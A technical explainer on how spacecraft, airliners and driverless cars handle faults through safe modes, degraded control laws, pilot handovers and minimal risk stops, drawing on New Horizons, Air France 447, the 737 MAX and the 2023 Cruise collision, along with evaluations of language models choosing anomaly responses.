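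The car's switching distance has to allow for the reboot too. If the reboot takes half a second, and the last acceleration command could stay in effect throughout, the supervisor must plan for 0.6 seconds without control instead of 0.1. It would have to switch about 60 m from the wall instead of 43 m.

Restarting can recover software that has stopped, but it doesn't correct software that computes the wrong output. Abdi and colleagues assume that a fault can stop the supervisor or the backup controller from producing output but can't change what they compute. They also assume that faults don't alter the sensor readings, and that restarts are far enough apart for every critical task to complete its cycle. A bug that crashes the computer whenever it encounters a particular situation would violate the last assumption, because the computer would reboot into the same situation and crash again.

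## Spacecraft: safe mode when no operator can respond in time

Spacecraft stop what they were doing after a fault because a computer that reboots into the situation that crashed it will crash again. New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, normally responds to a serious fault by suspending its command sequence and waiting for instructions from Earth, as Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*.

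*Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) gives the usual definition of a spacecraft's safe mode. The spacecraft switches off non-essential equipment and holds an attitude (the direction it faces) in which it generates more power than it uses, stays at a stable temperature and can receive commands. For a solar-powered spacecraft, that means turning its panels to the Sun, which a simple sensor can find even if the computer has lost track of time and position. The spacecraft then opens a low-rate radio link, usually through a wide-beam antenna, which carries fewer bits per second than a narrow-beam one but still reaches Earth when the pointing is poor.

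New Horizons gets its power from a radioactive source, so it doesn't need to face the Sun to keep running. It has two safe modes, spinning with either its main dish pointed at Earth or its axis pointed at the Sun. In the Sun-pointing mode it can still receive commands through a smaller antenna, because from Pluto's distance Earth is never more than about 2 degrees from the Sun.

### From a failed part to the whole vehicle

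A spacecraft usually enters safe mode only when more limited responses fail or aren't enough. Engineers first try to deal with a fault at the level of the failed part, for instance by switching to a spare star tracker (a camera that works out the spacecraft's orientation from the stars), because the mission can then continue. If the fault affects more than one part, the software may reset a computer or switch to its backup. To match responses to faults, engineers list the ways each part could fail. *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019) describes how they trace each failure's effects from the component to the spacecraft and the mission, then grade its severity.

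On New Horizons, each fallback level needs less information than the one above it. The spacecraft stores its predicted path as a set of fitted curves, each valid for a limited time. If its accurate curves have all expired, it uses a coarser one that is good enough to find the Earth, and enters the Earth-pointing safe mode so that operators can send new curves. If every stored curve is invalid, it can still find the Sun with its Sun sensor.

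The levels also need some independence, since a crashed computer can't switch control to its backup. On New Horizons, the unit that distributes electrical power also monitors traffic on the data bus and can switch from one main computer to the other.

Entry into safe mode is automatic because a radio signal from Pluto takes 4.5 hours to reach Earth. An operator can help only if the fault's time to criticality is longer than the signal's round trip plus the time needed to work out an answer. Leaving safe mode is a harder decision than entering it, because somebody has to know what was wrong, while the software can enter as soon as it detects that something is. The readings alone may not help, since faulty equipment, like the drone's stopped motor, can look healthy once it is off. A spacecraft can stay in a healthy safe mode for days, so waiting for people to diagnose the fault usually does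 little harm compared with repeating it.

### New Horizons, July 2015

On 4 July 2015, ten days before the Pluto flyby, controllers in Maryland lost contact with New Horizons at 1:54 p.m. and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly*. The spacecraft had switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and started transmitting again. Its signals took 4.5 hours to reach Earth, so it had done all this by about 10:45 a.m., more than three hours before the controllers noticed the silence.

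New Horizons entered safe mode because two simultaneous jobs overloaded its main computer's processor, project manager Glen Fountain explained at a briefing covered in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015). The team was copying the flyby commands into the computer's permanent memory while the computer was compressing scientific data to make room on its recorder. NASA's investigation found no hardware or software fault on the spacecraft and traced the incident to a timing flaw in the command sequence.

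The spacecraft then pointed its antenna at Earth and waited, as Crockett (2015) reports in *New Horizons recovers from overload, is on track for Pluto flyby*. A review board met at 4 p.m. that day. By 6 July the engineers had moved operations back to the main computer and sent up the flyby commands. NASA (2015) scheduled normal science to resume at 12:34 p.m. on 7 July, about 71 hours after the loss of contact. Because signals took nine hours to make the round trip, the team had time to send a command and wait for its result at most seven times.

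Nothing on the spacecraft was broken, but its software could not determine that, and its caution did little harm to the mission. Lakdawalla reports a loss of 30 observations out of 496, none of which the mission's main goals required. Some were lost because Alan Stern, who led the science team, decided to give up the remaining observations before the flyby so that everyone could concentrate on the recovery.

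### When stopping would lose the mission

The same response ten days later could have ruined the mission, because New Horizons couldn't turn round and fly past Pluto again. So its designers created a mode called Encounter State, which replaced the usual rules for nine days, starting a week before closest approach. In this mode the software still responded to faults, but it kept the command sequence running and tried to save as many observations as possible. Fountain said that after a reset the computer would rejoin the timeline in about 7 minutes.

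The designers also planned the observations to allow for that gap. According to Rogers and Flanigan, the team scheduled several observations for every essential goal, spread over time and using multiple or redundant instruments, so that no single fault could prevent the team from meeting it. The team also started the sequence early enough that, if the spacecraft entered safe mode just beforehand, they could find and fix the fault and rejoin the sequence before the essential observations began. The July overload happened only three days before the sequence was due to start.

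Restricting safe mode meant more had to go right without help from Earth, so the team rehearsed on the spacecraft itself. In 2012 they ran the busiest 22 hours of the flyby, and in 2013 a fuller version. They normally relied on a simulator for new activities, but New Horizons had spent little time in Encounter State and would get only one attempt at the flyby.

Entering orbit around a planet leaves even less time for a pause. Suppose a probe passes 400 km above Mars at 5.5 km/s, where the escape speed is about 4.75 km/s. Its engine slows it by 0.6 m/s every second, so it must fire for about 20 minutes before Mars's gravity can capture the probe. (These figures are illustrative and ignore the change in height during the burn.) If the probe shut down its engine halfway and waited for instructions from Earth, it would travel some 4,000 km further during a 14-minute signal round trip. It would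 still be moving too fast to enter orbit, and the same braking removes less energy further from the planet. A fail-operational response would quickly switch to spare equipment and keep the engine on or restart it.

### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

This problem develops more slowly for probes with electric engines. The engines produce little thrust and have to fire for weeks or months at a time, so each day in safe mode puts the probe further behind schedule. Mission planners therefore want to know how often to expect safe mode.

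The main data come from a study by Imken and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2018. Pujari and colleagues describe their database, which has 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, launched in 1989. Imken and colleagues fitted one Weibull distribution to the times between entries and another to the recovery times. This distribution gives the probability that an event has happened by time *t* as

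$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

The scale λ is the time by which about 63% of the events have happened. The shape *k* determines how the risk of another event changes with the time since the last one. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the risk falls the longer the spacecraft goes without an event.

Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post that draws on the study, gives a 60% chance of a safe-mode entry within 200 days. If the risk is constant, the average time before an entry is about 218 days, and the chance of at least one during a nine-month cruise is 71%. If each recovery also took three days, like New Horizons', the spacecraft would be out of action for a little over 1% of the time on average. Planners need more than this average because one long outage during a critical month of thrust does more damage than several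 short ones at other times. Pujari and colleagues instead simulate many missions and find the outage that only 5%, 1% or 0.3% of them exceed.

Recovery time here runs from entry into safe mode to the return to normal operations. Besides any repair, it includes the wait for the next scheduled radio contact, the investigation and the time commands take to reach the spacecraft. A spacecraft whose team checks on it once a week could therefore have a long recovery time after a trivial fault.

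The fit also rests on some strong assumptions. It treats all the events as independent draws from one population, although a small asteroid probe and a large Saturn orbiter have little in common. It excludes cascades, in which one safe-mode entry leads to another, so it can't be used to estimate how often leaving safe mode too soon goes wrong. It also ignores quiet periods still under way when the data ended, which makes entries look somewhat more frequent than they are. Pujari and colleagues tried splitting the data by type of mission, but the groups were very small, with only one mission each for the Moon, Saturn and the Kuiper Belt.

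Some future missions couldn't wait for instructions from the ground after a fault. In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) consider a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa with a finite battery and radiation steadily damaging its electronics. It might be able to communicate with Earth for only about 40 hours in every 85. A fault at the start of the silent period could leave it idle for 45 hours, draining its battery without doing any science.

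### Inferring the fault from a model

A spacecraft that is to recover by itself has to work out what went wrong. Model-based recovery does this with a description of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. *Automatic Recovery from Software Failure* explains the method. Every component has a set of modes, such as "open", "closed" and "stuck closed" for a valve. Each mode comes with constraints on what the sensors should show, and with probabilities of moving to other modes. (These are modes of single parts, whereas an operating mode describes the whole system.)

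After each command, the software looks for the most likely combination of component modes that agrees with the observations. If *mᵢ* is the old mode of component *i*, *m′ᵢ* its new mode and *u* the command, it chooses

$$\hat{m}' = \arg\max_{m'} \prod_i P(m'_i \mid m_i, u)$$

from the combinations that don't contradict any sensor reading.

Suppose the software opens a valve to fire an engine, and the flow sensor reads zero. The valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking, and the sensor has a 1 in 500 chance of failing, so a broken sensor is twice as likely as a stuck valve. Now suppose that the accelerometer, which also has a 1 in 500 chance of failing, shows no thrust. If the valve did open, both sensors must have failed at once, which has a chance of 1 in 250,000. A stuck valve explains both readings and is 250 times as likely.

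The software then searches for a configuration that restores thrust, the goal in this case. It might close the stuck branch and open a second valve that feeds the same engine. If several configurations would work, it compares their drawbacks, so it chooses to cycle a valve before firing an explosive one that works only once. Nobody has to write a rule for each combination of faults, because the software derives the response from the component models. A model can also include an "unknown" failure mode with no constraints, which fits any reading and so covers failures that nobody described.

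NASA tested automatic fault recovery on the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999, in an experiment called Remote Agent. A program named Livingstone did the diagnosis and reconfiguration. Engineers deliberately introduced faults during the week of the test. *Automatic Recovery from Software Failure* reports that the system detected and diagnosed the faults, then resolved them by reconfiguring the spacecraft's redundant hardware.

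An unplanned fault also occurred during the test. A timing error that ground tests hadn't exposed left two processes in Remote Agent's own software waiting for each other, so it failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule and the ground team had to step in. Livingstone couldn't infer this fault because its models described the spacecraft's hardware, not the program Livingstone was part of. As on New Horizons, the hardware was working properly and the problem was in the timing of its instructions.

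Later work extended the method to software. In one test, two rovers were searching a simulated Martian landscape when a large rock blocked the first rover's view. The system replanned so that the second rover looked from another side. When that rover's vision program didn't work well in the rock's shadow, the system switched to one that worked better in low light. But these models take effort to write, need updating whenever the software changes, and can be wrong. *Automatic Recovery from Software Failure* warns that an error in a model can hide a fault, produce a wrong diagnosis or blame a working component.

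Touma and colleagues use a model-based program to detect and locate faults on their prototype lander, and a state machine to choose the recovery. They use language models for other decisions, such as where to take a sample.

### Ten anomalies, three language models

de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, asked language models to choose the response itself. They wrote ten scenarios based on mission designs that included Mars navigation satellites, a swarm of tiny probes near Jupiter and buoys on a sea on Saturn's moon Titan. (One was an underwater minesweeper.) Each scenario gave the model a numerical description of the anomaly, the communication delay, the time before the event became critical and a fixed list of options. The model had to return a decision, a confidence and its reasoning.

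The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-A22B. They ran each of the ten scenarios three times per model at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 180 calls. They scored the decisions against answers from their own engineering calculations. At the less random setting, Llama's majority answer was right in eight scenarios, Qwen's in six and DeepSeek's in five.

A score of eight out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from 44% to 97% (at 95% confidence). The 180 calls don't narrow this range much, because they reuse the same ten scenarios and the models nearly always repeated their answers.

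The researchers also scored a simple rule that always takes the most cautious option, and it got none of the ten right. They treat this as evidence that the models add value, but it also means that the most cautious option was never correct in this test. A model that cannot identify when to enter safe mode could therefore still get full marks, even though that is often the most important decision in real operations.

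The models could agree and still be wrong. In the swarm scenario a clock was drifting, and both Llama and Qwen chose to correct it immediately, each with a confidence of 0.92. The right answer was to tolerate the drift, because the correction took 8 minutes and lost more science than it saved. Both models probably made this mistake because correcting a faulty clock sounds sensible and neither properly accounted for the 8 minutes. In the Titan scenario, DeepSeek made the opposite mistake by repeatedly choosing to continue full science with 10% too little power.

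Confidence didn't help either. It averaged 0.84 for right answers and 0.82 for wrong ones, so no threshold would have separated them. De Curtò and colleagues recommend majority voting instead. But with these accuracies, a vote across the three models would produce a correct majority only 70% of the time even if their errors were independent, which is worse than using Llama alone. Voting also can't correct errors the models share, like the one about the clock.

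The paper also claims that the models are fast enough to run on a spacecraft, because calls averaged 1.96 seconds, under the 2-second limit. But the models ran on a commercial cloud service, and a spacecraft's radiation-hardened processor is far slower. An average just under the limit also doesn't show that every call met it.

### SatMend: the language model stays on the ground

The language model can stay on the ground if the spacecraft can survive until its next contact with Earth. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to repair software on groups of satellites in low orbit, where the radio delay is negligible but a satellite is often out of sight of any ground station.

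On the ground, language-model agents read the alerts, source code and test results, and decide whether an application needs new code, a restart or its old configuration. When an agent changes code, a separate program called the validator builds it and runs functional checks, and only a version that passes can go to the satellites. An update program on each satellite then installs the repair and tests the application again. It runs separately from the applications, so it can repair them when they fail. Once a complete repair and its commands reach the gateway satellite, which relays data to the others, the rest of the work can continue without contact with the ground.

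Luo and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 16, 32 and 64 satellites. Each satellite had one faulty application, and in half of the six set-ups the gateway's relay software was broken too. The system had 10 minutes to make repairs, and in most set-ups it had contact with the ground for only the first 90 seconds. The researchers compared it with existing repair methods using the same language model, and with a fixed rule table that could restart applications or restore their configurations.

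| Method | Restored, gateway working (of 112) | Restored, gateway broken (of 112) | Total (of 224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatMend | 112 | 80 | 192 |
| RepairAgent | 98 | 26 | 124 |
| SWE-Search | 89 | 26 | 115 |
| Rule table | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The rule table's total understates its performance. Of the 224 faults, 140 were code faults that no restart could fix. With a working gateway, the table made 36 repairs, the same as the number of faults that a restart or an old configuration could fix. The comparison therefore shows that language models can rewrite code, which the table can't, but not that they choose better among the responses available to both.

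SatMend's lead over the other language-model methods came mostly from set-ups with a broken gateway, where a repair is useless until the path to the other satellites works again. In one 16-satellite case, SatMend restored the gateway after 28 seconds and every faulty application after 79 seconds, before the first contact ended. RepairAgent fixed the gateway almost as quickly but took 246 seconds to finish, because its last code repair wasn't ready until 233 seconds, well into the second contact. SatMend also sends each repair as soon as it is ready. When the researchers held back the same code repairs until all were finished, the number of applications restored in one 32-satellite set-up fell from 32 to 8.

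Even SatMend restored only half of the 64 faulty applications in the hardest case, with 64 satellites and a broken gateway. The 224 faults were copies of just five kinds, all planted by the researchers, so the total is weak evidence of how SatMend would handle unfamiliar bugs. The design also depends on the satellites' update programs, which kept working throughout the tests. If one failed, the ground would have no way to install even a correct repair.

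## Airliners: handing control to pilots and letting them take it back

A spacecraft in safe mode can wait days for people to work out what went wrong. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, but it has pilots on board, so when the automation can't handle a fault, it usually gives them control. Pilots can also take control when they think the automation is wrong. Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left two pilots to fly by hand. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 as their pilots struggled to overcome flight-control software.

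### Normal, alternate and direct law

On an Airbus A330, the pilot's side-stick sends electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus calls the rules for this calculation control laws. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, describes them in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

| Control law | Stick forward or back | Stick left or right | Protection against a stall |
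|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes over | Commands a rate of roll | Computers limit the angle of attack |
| Alternate | Same as in normal law | Commands a rate of roll (alternate 1) or moves the surfaces directly (alternate 2) | A warning only |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | A warning only |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the airflow separates from the wing, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In normal law, the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate and direct law, which are degraded modes, the pilot can still steer but has fewer limits to rely on.

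The computers change control law when they can't determine the airspeed. They have three measurements and normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2 law. They also change to alternate 2 if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This voting works well when one probe is bad, but less well when weather affects all three.

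### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving one co-pilot flying and the other monitoring. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two, according to BEA.

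| Time (UTC) | Automation and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. Alternate 2 replaces normal law. | The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. | Neither pilot mentions a stall. |
| 2:10:16 | The left-hand display shows far too low a speed. | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds, then mentions alternate law. |
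| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed is valid again, at 223 knots. | The monitoring pilot has asked for a descent, but the aircraft is still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:11:42 | Within seconds, all the recorded speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. | The captain returns. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. | |

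The automation mostly did what its designers intended. It rejected inconsistent speed readings, disconnected the functions that relied on them and changed to a control law with fewer protections. The pilot's inputs caused the climb. He raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and at one point the aircraft was climbing at 7,000 feet a minute, which greatly reduced its speed. It peaked at about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still above the horizon.

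BEA simulated the first 54 seconds after 2:10:00 as if the pilot hadn't touched the stick. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. It therefore needed little more than gentle steering to keep the wings level. Neither pilot called for the written procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to switch off the automatic guidance and set a pitch and thrust from a table.

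In the 17 similar events BEA looked at, few crews used the procedure either, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation. BEA concluded that other crews might also have failed to react to the first, brief warning. But the known cases of probe icing hadn't taken aircraft far off their flight paths, so the sustained climb was unusual. BEA lists several possible reasons for the climb, including stress and the pilot's earlier wish to fly above the clouds, without settling on one. The 17 events don't measure how the displays or training affected crews' reactions, because the crews met different conditions and nobody varied the displays or training to test their effect.

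### What the instruments showed

The screen that lists faults showed the crew that they had lost the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the normal-law protections. It did not show the cause, which was that the blocked probes had led the computers to reject the airspeeds. The screen also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thinks could lead a crew to worry about flying too fast when the danger was flying too slowly.

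The stall warning was misleading in a different way because it stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the A330 treats its angle-of-attack readings as invalid and turns off the warning. This prevents false alarms, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. But the stalled aircraft was falling with such a large angle of attack that its measured speeds dropped below 60 knots.

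When the pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. When he pulled the nose up, it could stop again. The correct action therefore seemed to cause the problem, and BEA found at least two occasions when the pilot responded to the returning warning by pulling up. By then it was probably too late to recover, so this logic explains the confusion during the descent better than the stall. As with PX4's flight-time failsafe, missing data had the same effect as data showing no danger.

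### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person misunderstands which mode the automation is in, or what it does in that mode, and acts on the misunderstanding. The A330's flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer to follow a chosen path, may have caused mode confusion. Before the fault, the bars directed the aircraft to hold its cruising altitude. They disappeared when the speed readings disagreed and came back by themselves when two readings agreed again, but then they directed a climb, at 6,000 feet a minute and later at 1,400.

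Only a small text field on the display showed the new mode, and neither pilot read it out. BEA suggests that the pilot flying followed the bars because he thought they would keep him at cruising altitude. He may also have believed that the aircraft couldn't stall, which is true in normal law, even though his colleague had just mentioned alternate law. These are inferences from what the pilots did and said.

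The two pilots may not have agreed on who was flying. At 2:11:37, the monitoring pilot announced that he was taking control and gave his side-stick priority. The other pilot took priority back almost immediately without saying so. The sticks aren't mechanically linked, and neither pilot can easily see the other's inputs, so an unannounced change of control is hard to notice.

### Bainbridge's ironies

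The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem decades earlier. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which tend to be the hardest cases. The operator is also less practised at handling them, because the automation now does the routine work that kept those skills fresh. More reliable automation leaves even fewer occasions to practise. An operator who has only been monitoring also has to work out what the process is doing before they can control it.

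The Air France crew's training fits this argument. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in sessions where they expected the warning. Airline pilots in general had almost no practice flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. The crew had practised for unreliable airspeed a few months before the accident, but without the many fault messages that appeared that night.

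More hand-flying would be only a partial remedy, because the crew also failed to diagnose the fault. Removing the pilots isn't an obvious remedy either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge's paper, objects to treating variation in human performance only as a liability. It argues that training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances.

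### The 737 MAX and a false reading that kept returning

On the 737 MAX, pilots had to deal with automation that kept acting. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It does this if the angle of attack gets too high while the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up. Pilots normally control the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser that move with the control column. The stabiliser is much larger, so if it is far enough out of position, the elevators can't counteract it.

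Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off in March 2019, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The FAA's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) found that on each flight, false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor had activated MCAS. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS didn't compare them. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair.

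The false reading made MCAS repeat itself:

1. MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down by a fixed amount.
2. The pilot uses an electric trim switch to move it back, then releases the switch.
3. Releasing the switch resets MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, the reading is still high, so MCAS moves the stabiliser again from wherever it now is.

If the pilot doesn't undo each movement completely, the errors add up. Suppose, for illustration, that MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot trims back 2 degrees. Each cycle leaves the stabiliser half a degree further nose-down, so after eight cycles it is 4 degrees too far nose-down. The five-second pause works like a very short dwell time, but it doesn't help because MCAS can act again on the same evidence.

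To stop MCAS permanently, the pilots had to recognise that the stabiliser was running away and flip two cutout switches between their seats. These disconnect the electric trim motor, so the pilots' own trim switches stop working too. The stabiliser stays where MCAS left it, and the crew has to move it back with a hand-turned wheel, which becomes very hard to turn at high speed. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but couldn't trim the aircraft by hand, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after the electric trim came back on.

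The FAA had made a revised version of this procedure mandatory nine days after the Lion Air crash, as an interim measure while Boeing worked on the software. The procedure depended on pilots responding correctly and quickly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Indonesia's investigators found a similar weakness in the original design. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Bellamy (2019) reports that the investigators' 89 findings also covered training, pilots' reporting of earlier faults and the certification of the aircraft.

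### What the redesign changed

The redesigned software compares both sensors before it activates MCAS. If they disagree, MCAS does not move the stabiliser, so the computer doesn't have to identify the faulty one.

After a high angle-of-attack reading activates MCAS, the reading must also return to a low value before MCAS can activate again. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore cause at most one activation, even if the comparison failed. A reading that jumped between high and low could still cause several. For that case, a third safeguard stops MCAS from moving the stabiliser beyond the point where the elevators can control the nose. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, this limit means the pilot can now always counteract MCAS with the control column alone.

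The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The review found another, extremely remote computer fault that did need a quick response, so Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands. This changed the design principle as well as the software, because the original design had treated the pilots' reaction as part of the protection.

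### Automation that limits pilots and automation that yields

Some designers would have the automation enforce limits the pilot can't exceed. The A330's normal law does this, and pulling back on the stick wouldn't have stalled flight 447 if normal law had still been active. The F-16's ground collision system is an even clearer example. People under stress sometimes hold the wrong input for a long time, and a limit works even if they don't understand the situation.

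Others think the automation should always give way to the pilot, who may know something that the sensors don't detect. MCAS supports their view. It was meant to keep the aircraft away from high angles of attack, but when it received a false reading, it worked against pilots who were correctly trying to raise the nose. Air France took a similar approach in its operating instructions, which told pilots to disconnect an automatic system if they didn't expect its behaviour and couldn't immediately explain it.

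The A330 combined the two approaches by enforcing limits while its data agreed and lifting them when the data conflicted. This was reasonable, since a limit based on a false airspeed could itself be dangerous, but it meant that the pilots lost their protection when their instruments were least reliable. The redesigned MCAS suggests a better compromise for functions that act on uncertain data, which is to let the automation act but never with more authority than the pilot can overcome. This wouldn't work for the F-16 system, because an unconscious pilot can't correct anything. That system needs full authority, so it also needs better evidence before it acts.

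### What makes an override usable

Pilots could in principle overrule MCAS throughout both 737 MAX flights, and the Air France crew had full manual control. But an override helps only if people notice an alert, can understand the system's state, and have enough time to take an action that works.

A crew can miss an alert even when it is loud. BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload may not register a warning sound, especially if it is rare or conflicts with what they see. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning, an altitude alert sounded for 34 seconds. BEA argues that a visual stall signal would have given the crew another chance to realise their mistake.

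The display should also show the cause of the problem if the computers have identified it. On the A330, the computers had detected the bad airspeeds but displayed only which functions had stopped working. On the 737 MAX, a message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. Boeing has since made it work on every aircraft.

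A handover must leave the crew enough time to notice the alert, understand it and act. If a crew needs 5 seconds to notice, 20 to diagnose and 5 to respond, the automation must hand over control at least 30 seconds before recovery becomes impossible, or keep the aircraft stable for that long itself. A driver asked to take over from an automated car also needs time for all three steps. BEA's simulation suggests that the Air France crew had nearly a minute in which they only needed to hold the aircraft steady. A message telling them to keep the wings level and hold the pitch might have let them use that time.

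Finally, the pilot's action has to take effect and last. If the automation undoes a correction five seconds later, the pilot has only paused the automation. The delivery drone's supervisor, by contrast, normally waits for the pilot to hand control back.

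## Driverless cars: stopping safely and asking people for help

Unlike an airliner, a driverless car that can't continue its trip can stop almost anywhere. But stopping can cause harm, depending on where the car stops and what is around or under it. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, tried to pull over in San Francisco with a pedestrian trapped beneath it. In December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis added to traffic jams in the same city while they waited for remote staff to answer.

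### From a fault to a stopped car

SAE, an engineering association, defines the levels of driving automation that most companies and regulators use. A level 3 system drives by itself in limited conditions, such as on a motorway, while a person in the driving seat stays ready to take over. When the system detects a fault or is about to leave those conditions, it issues a request to intervene. The person then performs what SAE calls the fallback, either driving on or stopping the car.

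Zheng and colleagues note that cars at level 4 and above operate without human fallback, so the system has to perform the fallback itself. A robotaxi may have nobody on board, and its remote staff usually answer questions instead of watching the road continuously. If they don't answer, the car still has to reach a safe state.

When a fault means it must stop, a driverless car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane or pulling over. This brings it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that serves as its safe mode. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, this state need not be the least risky option available, because SAE requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

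### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for automated lane keeping, a level 3 function. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to *UN R157* (2022), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

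The regulation calls the request to intervene a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. If the failure is severe, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 m in those 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 m and 9 seconds to stop. The system must therefore be able to drive about another half a kilometre after it asks for help. If a fault prevents this, it must start a manoeuvre immediately, whatever the driver is doing.

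UNECE also requires that as soon as the demand starts, the car suspends any built-in display the driver is using for something other than driving. This helps the driver notice the demand, but they still have to understand the traffic and take the wheel.

### How Autoware selects a manoeuvre

Autoware is open-source software for driverless vehicles. Autoware's *Fail-safe* describes a design much like Simplex, with a gate between the driving software and the vehicle:

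1. Diagnostic checks determine which operating modes are available.
2. If they detect an abnormality that rules out normal driving, the fail-safe module selects a manoeuvre.
3. The gate stops passing on the normal driving commands and passes on the manoeuvre's commands instead.
4. The software reports whether the manoeuvre is under way, has succeeded or has failed. After a failure, it generally tries another manoeuvre.

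The software can stop the car using one of three manoeuvres. In a comfortable stop, the car brakes quickly but gently enough for passengers. In an emergency stop, it brakes as hard as possible, and in a pull-over, it moves to the side of the road before stopping. By default, the software can switch from a comfortable stop or a pull-over to an emergency stop but not the other way, so it can't ease off the brakes partway through an emergency.

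Autoware's standard launch configuration leaves the pull-over switched off. Pulling over demands more of a damaged car than stopping, because the car has to steer, find a free space and check for cyclists on the way. Some manoeuvres run as a special mode of the normal planner, while others run as independent modules. Only an independent module can help if the planner has crashed.

Other programs can also request a manoeuvre. The standard configuration then blocks autonomous driving, remote control and local control until the program that made the request cancels it. Autoware has defined the request to intervene but not yet released it, so a company building a level 3 car would have to supply that part itself.

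### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) published a redacted analysis of the collision, written by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The times below combine Exponent's timeline with Koopman's.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
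|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends its first braking and steering commands. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving. |
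| 5.8 | A wheel-speed discrepancy triggers a degraded state. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

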